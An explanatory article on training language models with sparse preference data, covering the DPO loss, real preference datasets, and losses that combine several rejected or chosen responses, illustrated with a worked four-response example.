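# Training language models on sparse preference data, where only a few responses per query are ranked

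## What is sparse preference data, and what does preference training do with it?

In preference training, a language model learns from judgements that one response to a query is better than another. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text and answer questions, and developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone or helpfulness. The data consists of queries, each with two or more responses and a judgement of which are better.

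Preference data is sparse when only a few responses to each query have been judged. In dense data, many responses to each query have been scored or ranked. As an example of sparse data, suppose that four language models (the generators) each answer the same query, and a judge, which may be a person or another language model, scores the responses from 1 to 10. Response A gets 9, B and C get 7 each, and D gets 4. The generators could have produced an enormous number of other responses to this query, but nobody has judged any of those.

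The name comes from *MPPO* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an Alibaba paper that proposes a training method for such data. It uses "sparse data scenario" for cases where different models have answered the same query but the responses do not form a dense set. The paper lists among its limitations that it drew no clear boundary between data-rich and data-scarce conditions, and there is no agreed threshold. The extremes are easy to classify, but the cases between them are harder. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes a clearly dense procedure in which one model writes a large batch of responses to each query, a reward model scores them all, and the researchers pick seven at set points along the range of scores, which yields 21 pairs per query. OpenAI's InstructGPT is harder to classify. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that people ranked between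 four and nine responses per query for it, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons, and the upper end could reasonably be called dense.

"Sparse" has other meanings in the same literature. It can mean that a dataset contains few queries, and so few comparisons in total. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, start from this kind of shortage but use the word to describe the reward function. If a reward depends on *d* features of a response and is learned from *n* comparisons, the best achievable error is of the order of *d*/*n*, so twice as many features require twice as much data for the same error. But many features may be irrelevant, as when a phone buyer cares about price, camera and interface and ignores a thousand other attributes. If only *k* of the *d* features matter, the error can fall to the order of *k* log(*d*/*k*)/*n*. Neither meaning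 concerns the number of responses per query. In the sense of Xie and colleagues, a million queries with four responses each are sparse, while a hundred queries with two hundred ranked responses each are dense. In a third usage, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, call feedback sparse when it consists only of a rating or a choice between two responses, as opposed to fine-grained feedback.

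### From imitation to comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole response *y* to a query *x*, written π(*y*|*x*), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that has just been trained on large amounts of text tends to continue a query instead of answering it. In Lambert's example, such a model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany.

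Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Developers collect queries with good responses and adjust the model to lower −log π(*y*|*x*), which raises the probability of each good response token by token. Preference training needs this stage. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), a report on a chat model from the company Hugging Face, found that without it, the model learned nothing from preference feedback. But supervised fine-tuning can only use response A as an example to imitate, not D as an example of what to avoid.

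Comparisons supply that missing information. The older way of exploiting them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins by training a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number *r*(*x*, *y*) for a query and a response. To fit this number to verdicts of the form "A beat B", one needs an assumption about how rewards produce verdicts. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses to the same query have rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, the chance that the first beats the second is

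$$\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. The formula also doesn't allow ties, since the two chances of winning always add up to 100%.

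The reward model learns by lowering −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the pairs, where "chosen" and "rejected" are the standard names for the winner and the loser. The loss does not include the judge's scores, so A's 9-to-7 win over B counts as much as its 9-to-4 win over D. Meta's Llama 2 added a margin to the loss to reflect the strength of each preference, but according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. Reducing scores to wins and losses remains the common practice.

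Preferences inferred from ratings can differ from the choices judges make when comparing responses directly. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of single responses and, separately, direct choices between pairs of the same responses. When they converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties, the results disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of comparisons for human judges and 59.4% for GPT-3.5. The disagreements were mostly between responses of similar quality, so in the example, "A beats D" is a safer inference from the scores than "A beats B".

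In the last step of RLHF, the policy (the language model being trained) generates responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

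### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the goal of RLHF, which for a single query is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

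The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the constant β sets its weight. Now define a new distribution over responses, which takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

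With this definition, the quantity to maximise becomes β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π\*. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. Since *Z*(*x*) does not depend on π, the best policy is π\*.

This solution is of little direct use. *Z*(*x*), the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every text the model could possibly write, and estimating it is expensive. The way around it is to solve the equation for the reward:

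$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the query and not on the response. Two responses to the same query therefore have the same term, and because the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference of their rewards, it drops out. If β log *Z*(*x*) happened to be 3, it would add 3 to the reward of A and 3 to the reward of B, and A's chance of beating B would stay where it was. Between responses to two different queries there would be no such cancellation. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy and the reference model alone:

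$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-\hat r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the current policy and *r̂* is the implicit reward. The implicit reward starts at zero for every response because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. It then rises or falls as training makes the response more or less probable.

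Suppose that partway through training the four responses have implicit rewards of 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.0 for C and −0.4 for D. With β at 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used, B is now about 148 times as probable as it was under the reference model. Over a 200-token response, that is an average increase of only about 2.5% per token. C's probability is unchanged, and D has become about 55 times less probable. The policy correctly ranks D last but ranks B above A, whereas the judge preferred A.

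Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to σ(*r̂*(rejected) − *r̂*(chosen)). This weight is above one half when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin in the correct order grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

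DPO is still widely used, though newer methods exist. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, say this is because it takes fewer resources than training on the policy's own fresh responses and works well where no program can check the answer. Lambert reads the comparisons as slightly favoring reinforcement learning, and says developers accept the difference because DPO is simpler.

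### Four responses, one pair

The DPO loss takes one chosen and one rejected response. The four responses in the example allow six comparisons, five of which are strict because B and C tie. The table gives the loss for each strict comparison at the implicit rewards above, and the weight it would have in a training step.

| Comparison | Judge's scores | Difference in implicit reward | DPO loss | Weight |
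|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 and 7 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| A over C | 9 and 7 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| A over D | 9 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| B over D | 7 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| C over D | 7 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 7 and 7 | tie | none | none |

Developers usually keep one of these pairs and discard the rest. Tunstall and colleagues did so with UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 queries in which GPT-4 scored four models' responses to each. They took the response with the highest score as chosen and one of the other three, at random, as rejected. They picked at random, rather than taking the worst response, to make the pairs more varied and the task harder. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses their version of the dataset, with 61,100 pairs for training. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*,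 call the reduction to one pair typical and say that another common way to do it is to pair the best response with the worst.

In the example, only the comparison of A over B would correct a mistake the policy currently makes. The random method selects this comparison one time in three. The best-against-worst method never selects it, because it always selects A over D, which the policy already ranks correctly and which has the smallest weight of A's three comparisons. Under either method, B and C can appear only as losers, although both beat D.

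The five comparisons overlap, so leaving out four of them doesn't lose four fifths of the information. Anyone who knows that A beats B and B beats D can infer that A beats D. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT reward model overfit when all the comparisons from one query were shuffled into the data as if they were unrelated, and the team fixed this by grouping and averaging them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Pairs* that splitting a ranking into separate pairs makes the supervision redundant and loses the ranking that connected them. Still, keeping only one pair discards what the judge found out about the other two responses, which somebody paid for. Xie and colleagues count this waste among the main drawbacks of DPO, and most of the newer methods try to make use of the discarded responses.

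Comparisons may also be missing or tied. A judge who names only the best of the four responses, producing what *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) calls best-of-*n* data, supplies three comparisons, all wins for A, and leaves the order of B, C and D unknown. B and C in the example are instead tied, because the judge compared them and preferred neither. The DPO loss cannot represent an unknown order or a tie. Bansal and colleagues, who trained a reward model on the same pairwise loss, removed every pair the judge had called equal because they reasoned that such a loss cannot learn from ties. A developer who instead breaks a tie by coin toss trains the policy on a preference the judge did not express.

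What the policy learns also depends on who wrote the responses. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes both responses in a pair. For datasets that other models wrote, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data. Sparse data normally has this mismatch, and each response also reflects the habits of the model that wrote it. If the model that wrote A often uses headings and the model that wrote D never does, then raising the probability of A and lowering that of D teaches the policy to write headings along with whatever made A the better answer. Such habits may cancel out over many queries if the winning model varies. Curci and colleagues show that they do not cancel out when one model always supplies the chosen response and another always supplies the rejected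 one, because any difference in style between the two then predicts which response was chosen, regardless of quality.

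## What do real datasets look like, and is sparse data more realistic than dense?

Five well-known preference datasets hold between two and nine responses per query. They differ considerably in who wrote the responses and who judged them, which largely determines whether it would have been practical to judge more responses.

### Who wrote and who judged the responses

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 33,000 queries to train InstructGPT's reward model. Some queries came from customers trying out an early version of the system, and contractors wrote others. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each query. OpenAI's own models wrote the responses, mostly versions that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. This gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how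 many responses were ranked per query. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the contractors with GPT-4. They took 63,967 queries from six public datasets and generated four responses to each, using models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 itself to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason for every score. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each response and gave an overall rating. Anyone using the dataset therefore has to choose which score to rank the responses by. Xie and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 10, which is presumably the overall rating, since the four separate scores only go up to 5.

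At six pairs per query, UltraFeedback should contain 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, about 11% fewer. Ties are the most likely reason, because each response's score is the average of four whole-number ratings and can take only 17 values.

A visitor to the website Chatbot Arena types any query, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues chose this format, described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same grading scale. By January 2024 the site had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, fewer than three per user on average, covering 50 models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of over 3 million votes.

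The site picks which two models compete and favors pairs of similar strength, where the winner is harder to predict. The site exists to rank models, but its votes have the same form as training data.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 samples judged by paid humans. Each sample has two responses, from two of 17 models. Three to five people judged every sample on a six-step scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. More than 6,400 people took part. Judges of science questions needed a relevant degree, and judges of code needed work experience as software engineers. The team kept the three verdicts that agreed best for each sample and dropped samples where even those were far apart. The resulting dataset contains over 120,000 human judgements.

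The newest of the five is the training data for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the preference data for the standard chat model covers 259,922 queries, each with one chosen and one rejected response. For many of these pairs, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The team assumed the large model's response was better without comparing the two. For other pairs, a GPT model judged responses from a pool of 22 generators. The first version of this method brought no improvement, probably because nearly all the generators were good and their responses differed too little. The team then included weak models in every judged set and used the worst response as the rejected one.

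| Dataset | Queries | Responses per query | Generators | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 33,000 | 4 to 9 | OpenAI's own models | ranking by a contractor |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 | 4 | 17 | GPT-4 scores |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 243,329 | 2 | 50 | vote by the user |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 2 | 17 | verdicts of 3 to 5 people |
| Olmo 3, chat model | 259,922 | 2 | a fixed large and small model, or a pool of 22 | model size, or a GPT judge |

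### Counting the missing comparisons

UltraFeedback's 17 generators form 136 possible pairs. Four generators, chosen at random, answer each query, so the dataset compares only 6 pairs per query, or about 4% of the total. The missing pairs differ from query to query. For example, GPT-4 and Vicuna may be compared on one query but not on the next.

Over the whole dataset, any two generators both answer about 2,800 queries (63,967 × 6 / 136). That is plenty to tell which is better on average, but it doesn't show which would have written the better response to a particular query. This matters because the model learns from particular responses in preference training.

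Because only four of the 17 generators are drawn at random for each query, the "chosen" response is often not the best that all 17 could have produced. The generator that would have written the best response has only a 4 in 17 chance of being drawn, so for about 76% of queries the top-scoring response is the best of four but not the best of 17. In the four-response example, A is chosen with a score of 9, but a fifth generator might have scored 10.

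The share is smaller still in datasets with two responses per query. HelpSteer3-Preference compares one of 136 possible pairs on each query, or 0.7%, and Chatbot Arena one of 1,225, or 0.08%. These percentages assume that each generator writes one response per query, but a generator can write a different response every time, so the number of possible comparisons has no practical limit. The percentages are useful for comparing datasets, but they don't measure how much information is missing.

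### The case for sparse data

Xie and colleagues say that sparse data reflects practical situations better than dense data, but they offer no evidence for this. They also call large amounts of human preference data "comparatively easy" to obtain, because models can quickly generate several responses to one query. Generating responses is quick, but people still have to judge them, and the cost of judging is the stronger argument for sparse data.

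If a judge compares every pair separately, *K* responses require *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight responses and 120 for sixteen. HelpSteer3-Preference uses at least three judges per comparison. With three, sixteen responses to one query would require 360 judgments.

This formula overstates the work, however, because judges don't have to compare every pair. A consistent judge can sort sixteen responses with at most 49 comparisons, or give each one a score. The judge also reads less per comparison as the group grows, because the query only has to be read once. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the query and earlier conversation average about 2,600 characters, and a response about 1,700. The table shows how much a judge would have to read at those lengths.

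| Responses | Characters to read | Comparisons obtained | Characters per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 9,400 | 6 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 17,900 | 36 | 500 |

This is why Ouyang and colleagues, who wanted to collect comparisons faster, asked for rankings of up to nine responses. Ranking saves less effort than it appears to in the table, because comparisons within a group overlap and nine long answers are harder to keep in mind than two. Still, the effort of human judgement is a better argument against groups of sixteen than against groups of four.

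Chat products also tend to produce sparse data, because they normally show one answer to a query and occasionally two. A thumbs-up on a single answer gives no comparison, and a pair of answers gives only one. Developers can get more by taking queries from the logs and generating new responses, as Wang and colleagues did with public collections of chatbot conversations, but the person who asked the question is then no longer there to judge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors, who had only the text of a query, may have misread what its author wanted. Developers who want the actual user's judgment are limited to about two responses, because the user is unlikely to read more.

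Live platforms still work this way. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena's main mode, which shows two answers and offers the same four voting buttons. Similar sites now collect votes on code completions and on answers to scientific questions. *DSArena* (2026) extends the format to data science, where each response is a complete analysis with a report, such as a PDF or slides. Few users would read eight such reports to rank them, so longer outputs make sparse human feedback more likely.

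### The case for dense data

These arguments apply to human judges, but much of today's training doesn't use human judges. After the preference stage, the Olmo 3 models go through reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes eight responses to each query. For mathematics, a program checks the final answer against the known one. For code, it runs tests, and for queries with precise instructions, such as a word limit, it checks whether the response follows them. In open-ended chat, another language model gives each response a score between 0 and 1. *Olmo 3* reports 1,400 steps of 64 queries for the smaller reasoning model, which at eight responses each comes to about 717,000 scored responses, or 2.8 times as many as in UltraFeedback.

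Dense data is also available for training on pairs or groups. Leng and colleagues built a dense dataset from the queries in the Olmo 3 preference data, which is sparse, by generating new responses with 16 models and scoring them with a reward model. For their smaller policies, they used 16 responses per query, with the best eight as chosen and the worst eight as rejected.

UltraFeedback is sparse by choice. Its judge is a language model, so a developer could have the other 13 generators answer each query and score the results. That would add about 832,000 responses, not many more than the Olmo 3 run scored. Xie and colleagues therefore test their method on sparse data, but for a task where denser data would be feasible to collect.

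Generating the responses for dense data takes compute, even when judging them takes little. Reasoning models need more, because their responses can be tens of thousands of tokens long. For its smaller reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team used 56 GPUs to generate responses and 16 to train on them.

Automatic labels can also be coarse. Eight responses form 28 pairs, but a program that marks each response right or wrong can only rank the pairs that contain one of each. Four right and four wrong responses give 16 ranked pairs, one right and seven wrong give 7, and eight right give none. Olmo 3 discards groups in which every response gets the same reward, because the policy can't learn anything from them.

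For tasks without a checkable answer, the accuracy of the judge matters more than the number of responses. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4, the judge in UltraFeedback, scores only 86.0% on RewardBench, which tests how well judges pick the better response. They also report that it tends to favor its own writing. More responses don't correct this bias, since the judge applies it to each one. Language-model judges also tend to favor long answers. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs for Olmo 3, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat queries, the Olmo 3 team removed pairs in which the responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

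### Which kind of data is realistic for which task

In 2026, dense data is more realistic than sparse data for mathematics, code with tests, and instructions that a program can check. A developer with two responses to such a query can generate and check six more. Developers still end up with sparse data when they reuse an older dataset or don't have the budget to generate more responses.

Sparse and dense data are both realistic in open-ended chat. The Olmo 3 models use pairs of responses in the preference stage and groups of eight in reinforcement learning. The value of dense scores depends on how good the judge is, and a good judge may itself depend on sparse human data. Wang and colleagues, for example, used their two-response samples to train reward models, which can then score any number of responses.

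Sparse data is still the realistic case when the judgements have to come from people. Specialist questions without a checkable answer need human judges, as does creative writing, because a program can't test whether a story is engaging. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, although they had the strongest models available as judges. Developers also need human judgements when they want to know what their own users prefer.

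## How can one loss use any number of rejected responses?

Several papers, including MPPO, propose ways to combine multiple rejected responses to a query in one loss. The proposals differ mainly in how strongly training lowers the probability of each rejected response.

That strength is easy to calculate. If a loss depends on the responses only through their implicit rewards *r̂*, its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of those rewards:

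$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\sum_i c_i\,\nabla \hat r_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat r_i}$$

A training step raises the reward of responses with negative coefficients and lowers the reward of those with positive coefficients. The push on a response is the size of its coefficient. In DPO, the upward and downward pushes both equal the weight in the earlier table, for example 0.57 for A over B.

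Leng and colleagues use these coefficients to save memory. In a group loss, each response's contribution to the gradient depends on the rewards of all the others, so a simple implementation must keep the intermediate results for the whole group in memory. Their version first computes the coefficients by running the policy without storing these results. It then treats the coefficients as constants and processes the responses separately, which gives the same gradient.

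In the formulas below, *r̂*<sub>+</sub> is the implicit reward of the chosen response, and *r̂*<sub>1</sub> to *r̂*<sub>N</sub> are those of the *N* rejected ones.

### Averaging over pairs

The simplest approach is to pair the chosen response with each rejected one and average the DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log\sigma(\hat r_+-\hat r_j),\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{N}\,\sigma(\hat r_j-\hat r_+)$$

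The push on each rejected response is its DPO weight divided by *N*. In the four-response example, with A chosen, this gives 0.191 for B, 0.150 for C and 0.118 for D. The upward push on A is their sum, 0.460.

The averaging comes from InstructGPT's reward model, which was trained on every pair in a ranking, not only those that include the winner. Shuffling these pairs into the dataset caused the overfitting described earlier, probably because each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the model would train on it eight times in a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues instead kept each query's comparisons together, so a batch of 64 queries could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. This also saves computation, because the model processes each of the nine responses once, while 36 separate pairs would need 72 runs.

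Averaging also keeps queries with many responses from dominating the loss, according to Lambert. Without it, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, also keeps a query's responses together in a batch. If they don't all fit, the rest go into the next one. This loses some comparisons, but no response appears twice.

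Averaging over every pair changes the result for the example. B loses to A but beats D, so the first comparison pushes B down and the second pushes it up. Over the five strict comparisons, the net downward push is only 0.057 for B and 0.010 for C, but 0.209 for D.

### Comparing with the average rejected response

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, average the rewards of the rejected responses before comparing them with the chosen one. They designed this margin loss for recommending films and games:

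$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_+-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r_j\Big),\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{N}\,\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\hat r_k-\hat r_+\Big)$$

When there are several chosen responses, Leng and colleagues average their rewards too.

Every rejected response gets the same push. In the example, the average reward of B, C and D is 0.033, which is 0.167 below A's, and each of the three gets a push of 0.153. Bai and colleagues see this uniformity as an advantage because the policy learns from a wider range of rejected responses. But the policy's only mistake in the example is ranking B above A, and B gets no larger a push than C or D.

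The loss can even come close to zero without correcting the mistake. Suppose training lowers D's reward to −10 and leaves the others unchanged. The average of the rejected rewards is then −3.17, far below A's 0.2, so the loss is only 0.03 and the push on each rejected response is 0.011, even though B's reward is still higher than A's. Under averaged pairs, B would still get a push of 0.191, because D's reward has no effect on the comparison between A and B.

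### Choosing one winner

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It describes a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The chance of picking a response is proportional to *e* raised to its reward. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is therefore

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}\times\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}\times\frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

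If the judge has only named A as the best, the order of the other three is unknown. Six rankings start with A. When their probabilities are added up, only the first factor remains, because the other factors cover every possible order of B, C and D and sum to 1. Chen, Tan and colleagues, in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, turned this factor into a loss in 2024. They replaced the reward with DPO's implicit reward, and the term β log *Z*(*x*) cancels as it does in DPO:

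$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}}=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_+}}{e^{\hat r_+}+\sum_{j}e^{\hat r_j}},\qquad c_j=\frac{e^{\hat r_j}}{e^{\hat r_+}+\sum_{k}e^{\hat r_k}}$$

Their policy recommends the next book, film or musical artist to a user. The chosen response is the title the user picked next, and the rejected ones are random other titles. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same loss to teach a policy to follow instructions with many requirements. They remove or reverse a requirement, have a language model answer the altered instruction, and use that answer as a rejected response to the original instruction.

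In the example, this loss gives A a 26.9% chance of winning, B 36.3%, C 22.0% and D 14.8%. The downward push on each rejected response equals its chance of winning, so it is 0.363 for B, 0.220 for C and 0.148 for D. The upward push on A is 0.731.

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which applies the loss to rejected images, splits this gradient into two factors. One is the overall weight, here 0.731, which is large when the policy is unlikely to pick the right winner. The other is each rejected response's share of that weight, which is about half for B. Chen and colleagues call a rejected response that the policy still rates highly, such as B, a hard negative. They consider the extra weight on hard negatives an advantage of the loss.

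The formula can also be written as a comparison with a single number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_+-\log\sum_{j}e^{\hat r_j}\Big)$$

The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so it depends mostly on the highest-rated rejected responses. The loss therefore still pushes B's reward down when D's reward is very low. If D's reward falls to −10, the push on B rises to 0.426.

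The Plackett-Luce model is known to handle similar responses poorly, because it treats each one as an independent alternative. If a fifth generator had written a near copy of B, A's chance of winning under the model would fall from 27% to 20%, even though a judge who prefers A to B would almost certainly prefer A to the copy too. Real datasets can contain such near copies when several generators belong to the same model family.

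Hong and colleagues point out that the loss has the same form as the contrastive learning loss InfoNCE. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on how much information two variables share, and more negative samples make the bound tighter. They take this as a theoretical reason to use more rejected responses. But the bound assumes negative samples are drawn independently of the query, and their rejected responses are answers to altered versions of the query. A tighter bound also doesn't guarantee a better policy.

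### The three losses compared

| Loss | Push up on A | Push down on B | Push down on C | Push down on D | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged pairs | 0.460 | 0.191 | 0.150 | 0.118 | 42% |
| Margin | 0.458 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 33% |
| Plackett-Luce choice | 0.731 | 0.363 | 0.220 | 0.148 | 50% |

The Plackett-Luce choice pushes B down almost twice as hard as averaged pairs do, mostly because its overall push is larger. A developer could offset that with a lower learning rate. The last column leaves out this effect, and the gap there is only 50% to 42%. An experiment that compares these losses at a single learning rate therefore partly measures the effect of the learning rate.

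With only one rejected response, all three losses are identical to DPO, because there is only one pair to average over, the average rejected reward is that response's reward, and the Plackett-Luce formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. If B were the only rejected response, every loss in the table would push it down by 0.574.

### Several chosen responses

A developer may also want to treat more than one response as good. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, compare a whole set of chosen responses, *P*, with a set of rejected ones, *R*. Their loss is based on the probability that a single response, drawn from the whole group in proportion to *e* raised to its implicit reward, belongs to the chosen set:

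$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{set}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{i\in P\cup R}e^{\hat r_i}}$$

If the chosen set contains only A, the numerator has one term and the loss is exactly the Plackett-Luce choice. The two differ only when the set contains more than one response.

When scores are available, Gupta and colleagues put every response that scores above the query's average in the chosen set. The average in the example is 6.75, so A, B and C are chosen and D is rejected. The downward push on D is 0.148. The loss divides an equal upward push among the chosen responses in proportion to *e* raised to their current rewards, giving 0.063 to B, 0.047 to A and 0.038 to C. B gets the most, which makes the policy's mistake slightly worse. The loss only requires the chosen responses together to outweigh the rejected ones, regardless of which chosen responses do so.

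Leng and colleagues test an alternative that compares one chosen response at a time with all the rejected ones, then averages the results. The push is 0.134 for C, 0.118 for A and 0.096 for B, so it is largest for the chosen response with the lowest reward.

Gupta and colleagues also propose a weighted version, which adds to each response's reward a multiple of its score's distance from the average. A is 2.25 points from the average, B and C are 0.25, and D is 2.75. With a multiple of 1, the push up is 0.318 for A, 0.058 for B and 0.035 for C, and the push down on D is 0.412, which corrects the mistake. But the algorithm in the paper's appendix uses the signed difference from the average, which is negative for D. The push on D then falls to 0.003, so the worst response has almost no effect on training.

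A stricter loss would require every chosen response to rank above every rejected one. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of this outcome is a sum over all possible orders of the chosen responses, and the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of chosen responses. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, derives a likelihood of this form and replaces it with a simpler approximation.

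Gupta and colleagues argue that more responses per query also make the policy less biased. They prove that the error in an attribute such as average length shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of chosen responses. But they assume that the trained policy's average length equals that of the chosen responses, so the proof shows only the familiar fact that larger samples have more accurate averages, which would hold for any loss. They also assume that the chosen responses are a random sample of all acceptable ones, which is false when responses are picked for their high scores.

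### Full rankings and scores

The Plackett-Luce choice with A as winner uses only the fact that A is best. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, use the rest of the ranking too. Their method, PRO, compares the best response with all the others, then removes it and compares the second best with those that remain, until only one is left. For *K* responses in order from best to worst, the loss is

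$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_{k}}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_{i}}}$$

This is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. Rafailov and colleagues had already derived this version of DPO in an appendix to their paper, and with two responses it is the ordinary DPO loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that the loss amounts to a series of classification problems, where the policy has to identify the best of the responses that remain at each step.

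The loss requires a complete order, but B and C are tied. Placing B ahead of C pushes A up by 0.731, B up by 0.140, C down by 0.120 and D down by 0.751. D gets the largest push because it loses at every step. Placing C ahead of B instead pushes B down by 0.571, so an arbitrary choice determines whether B becomes more or less probable.

These numbers use DPO's implicit reward. PRO instead scores each response by its average log probability per token, without a reference model, so with two responses it is a pairwise loss but not exactly DPO. It also adds a likelihood term for the best response, weighted by 0.05 × (*K* − 1)², which is 0.05 for two responses and 0.8 for five.

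PRO also aims to penalise a slightly worse response less than a much worse one. In every comparison, it multiplies each losing response's reward by the difference between the winner's score and that response's score, and the winner's reward by the largest of these differences. In A's comparison, the multipliers are 2 for B and C, and 5 for D and A. However, the formula divides by zero when B is compared with C, because their scores are equal.

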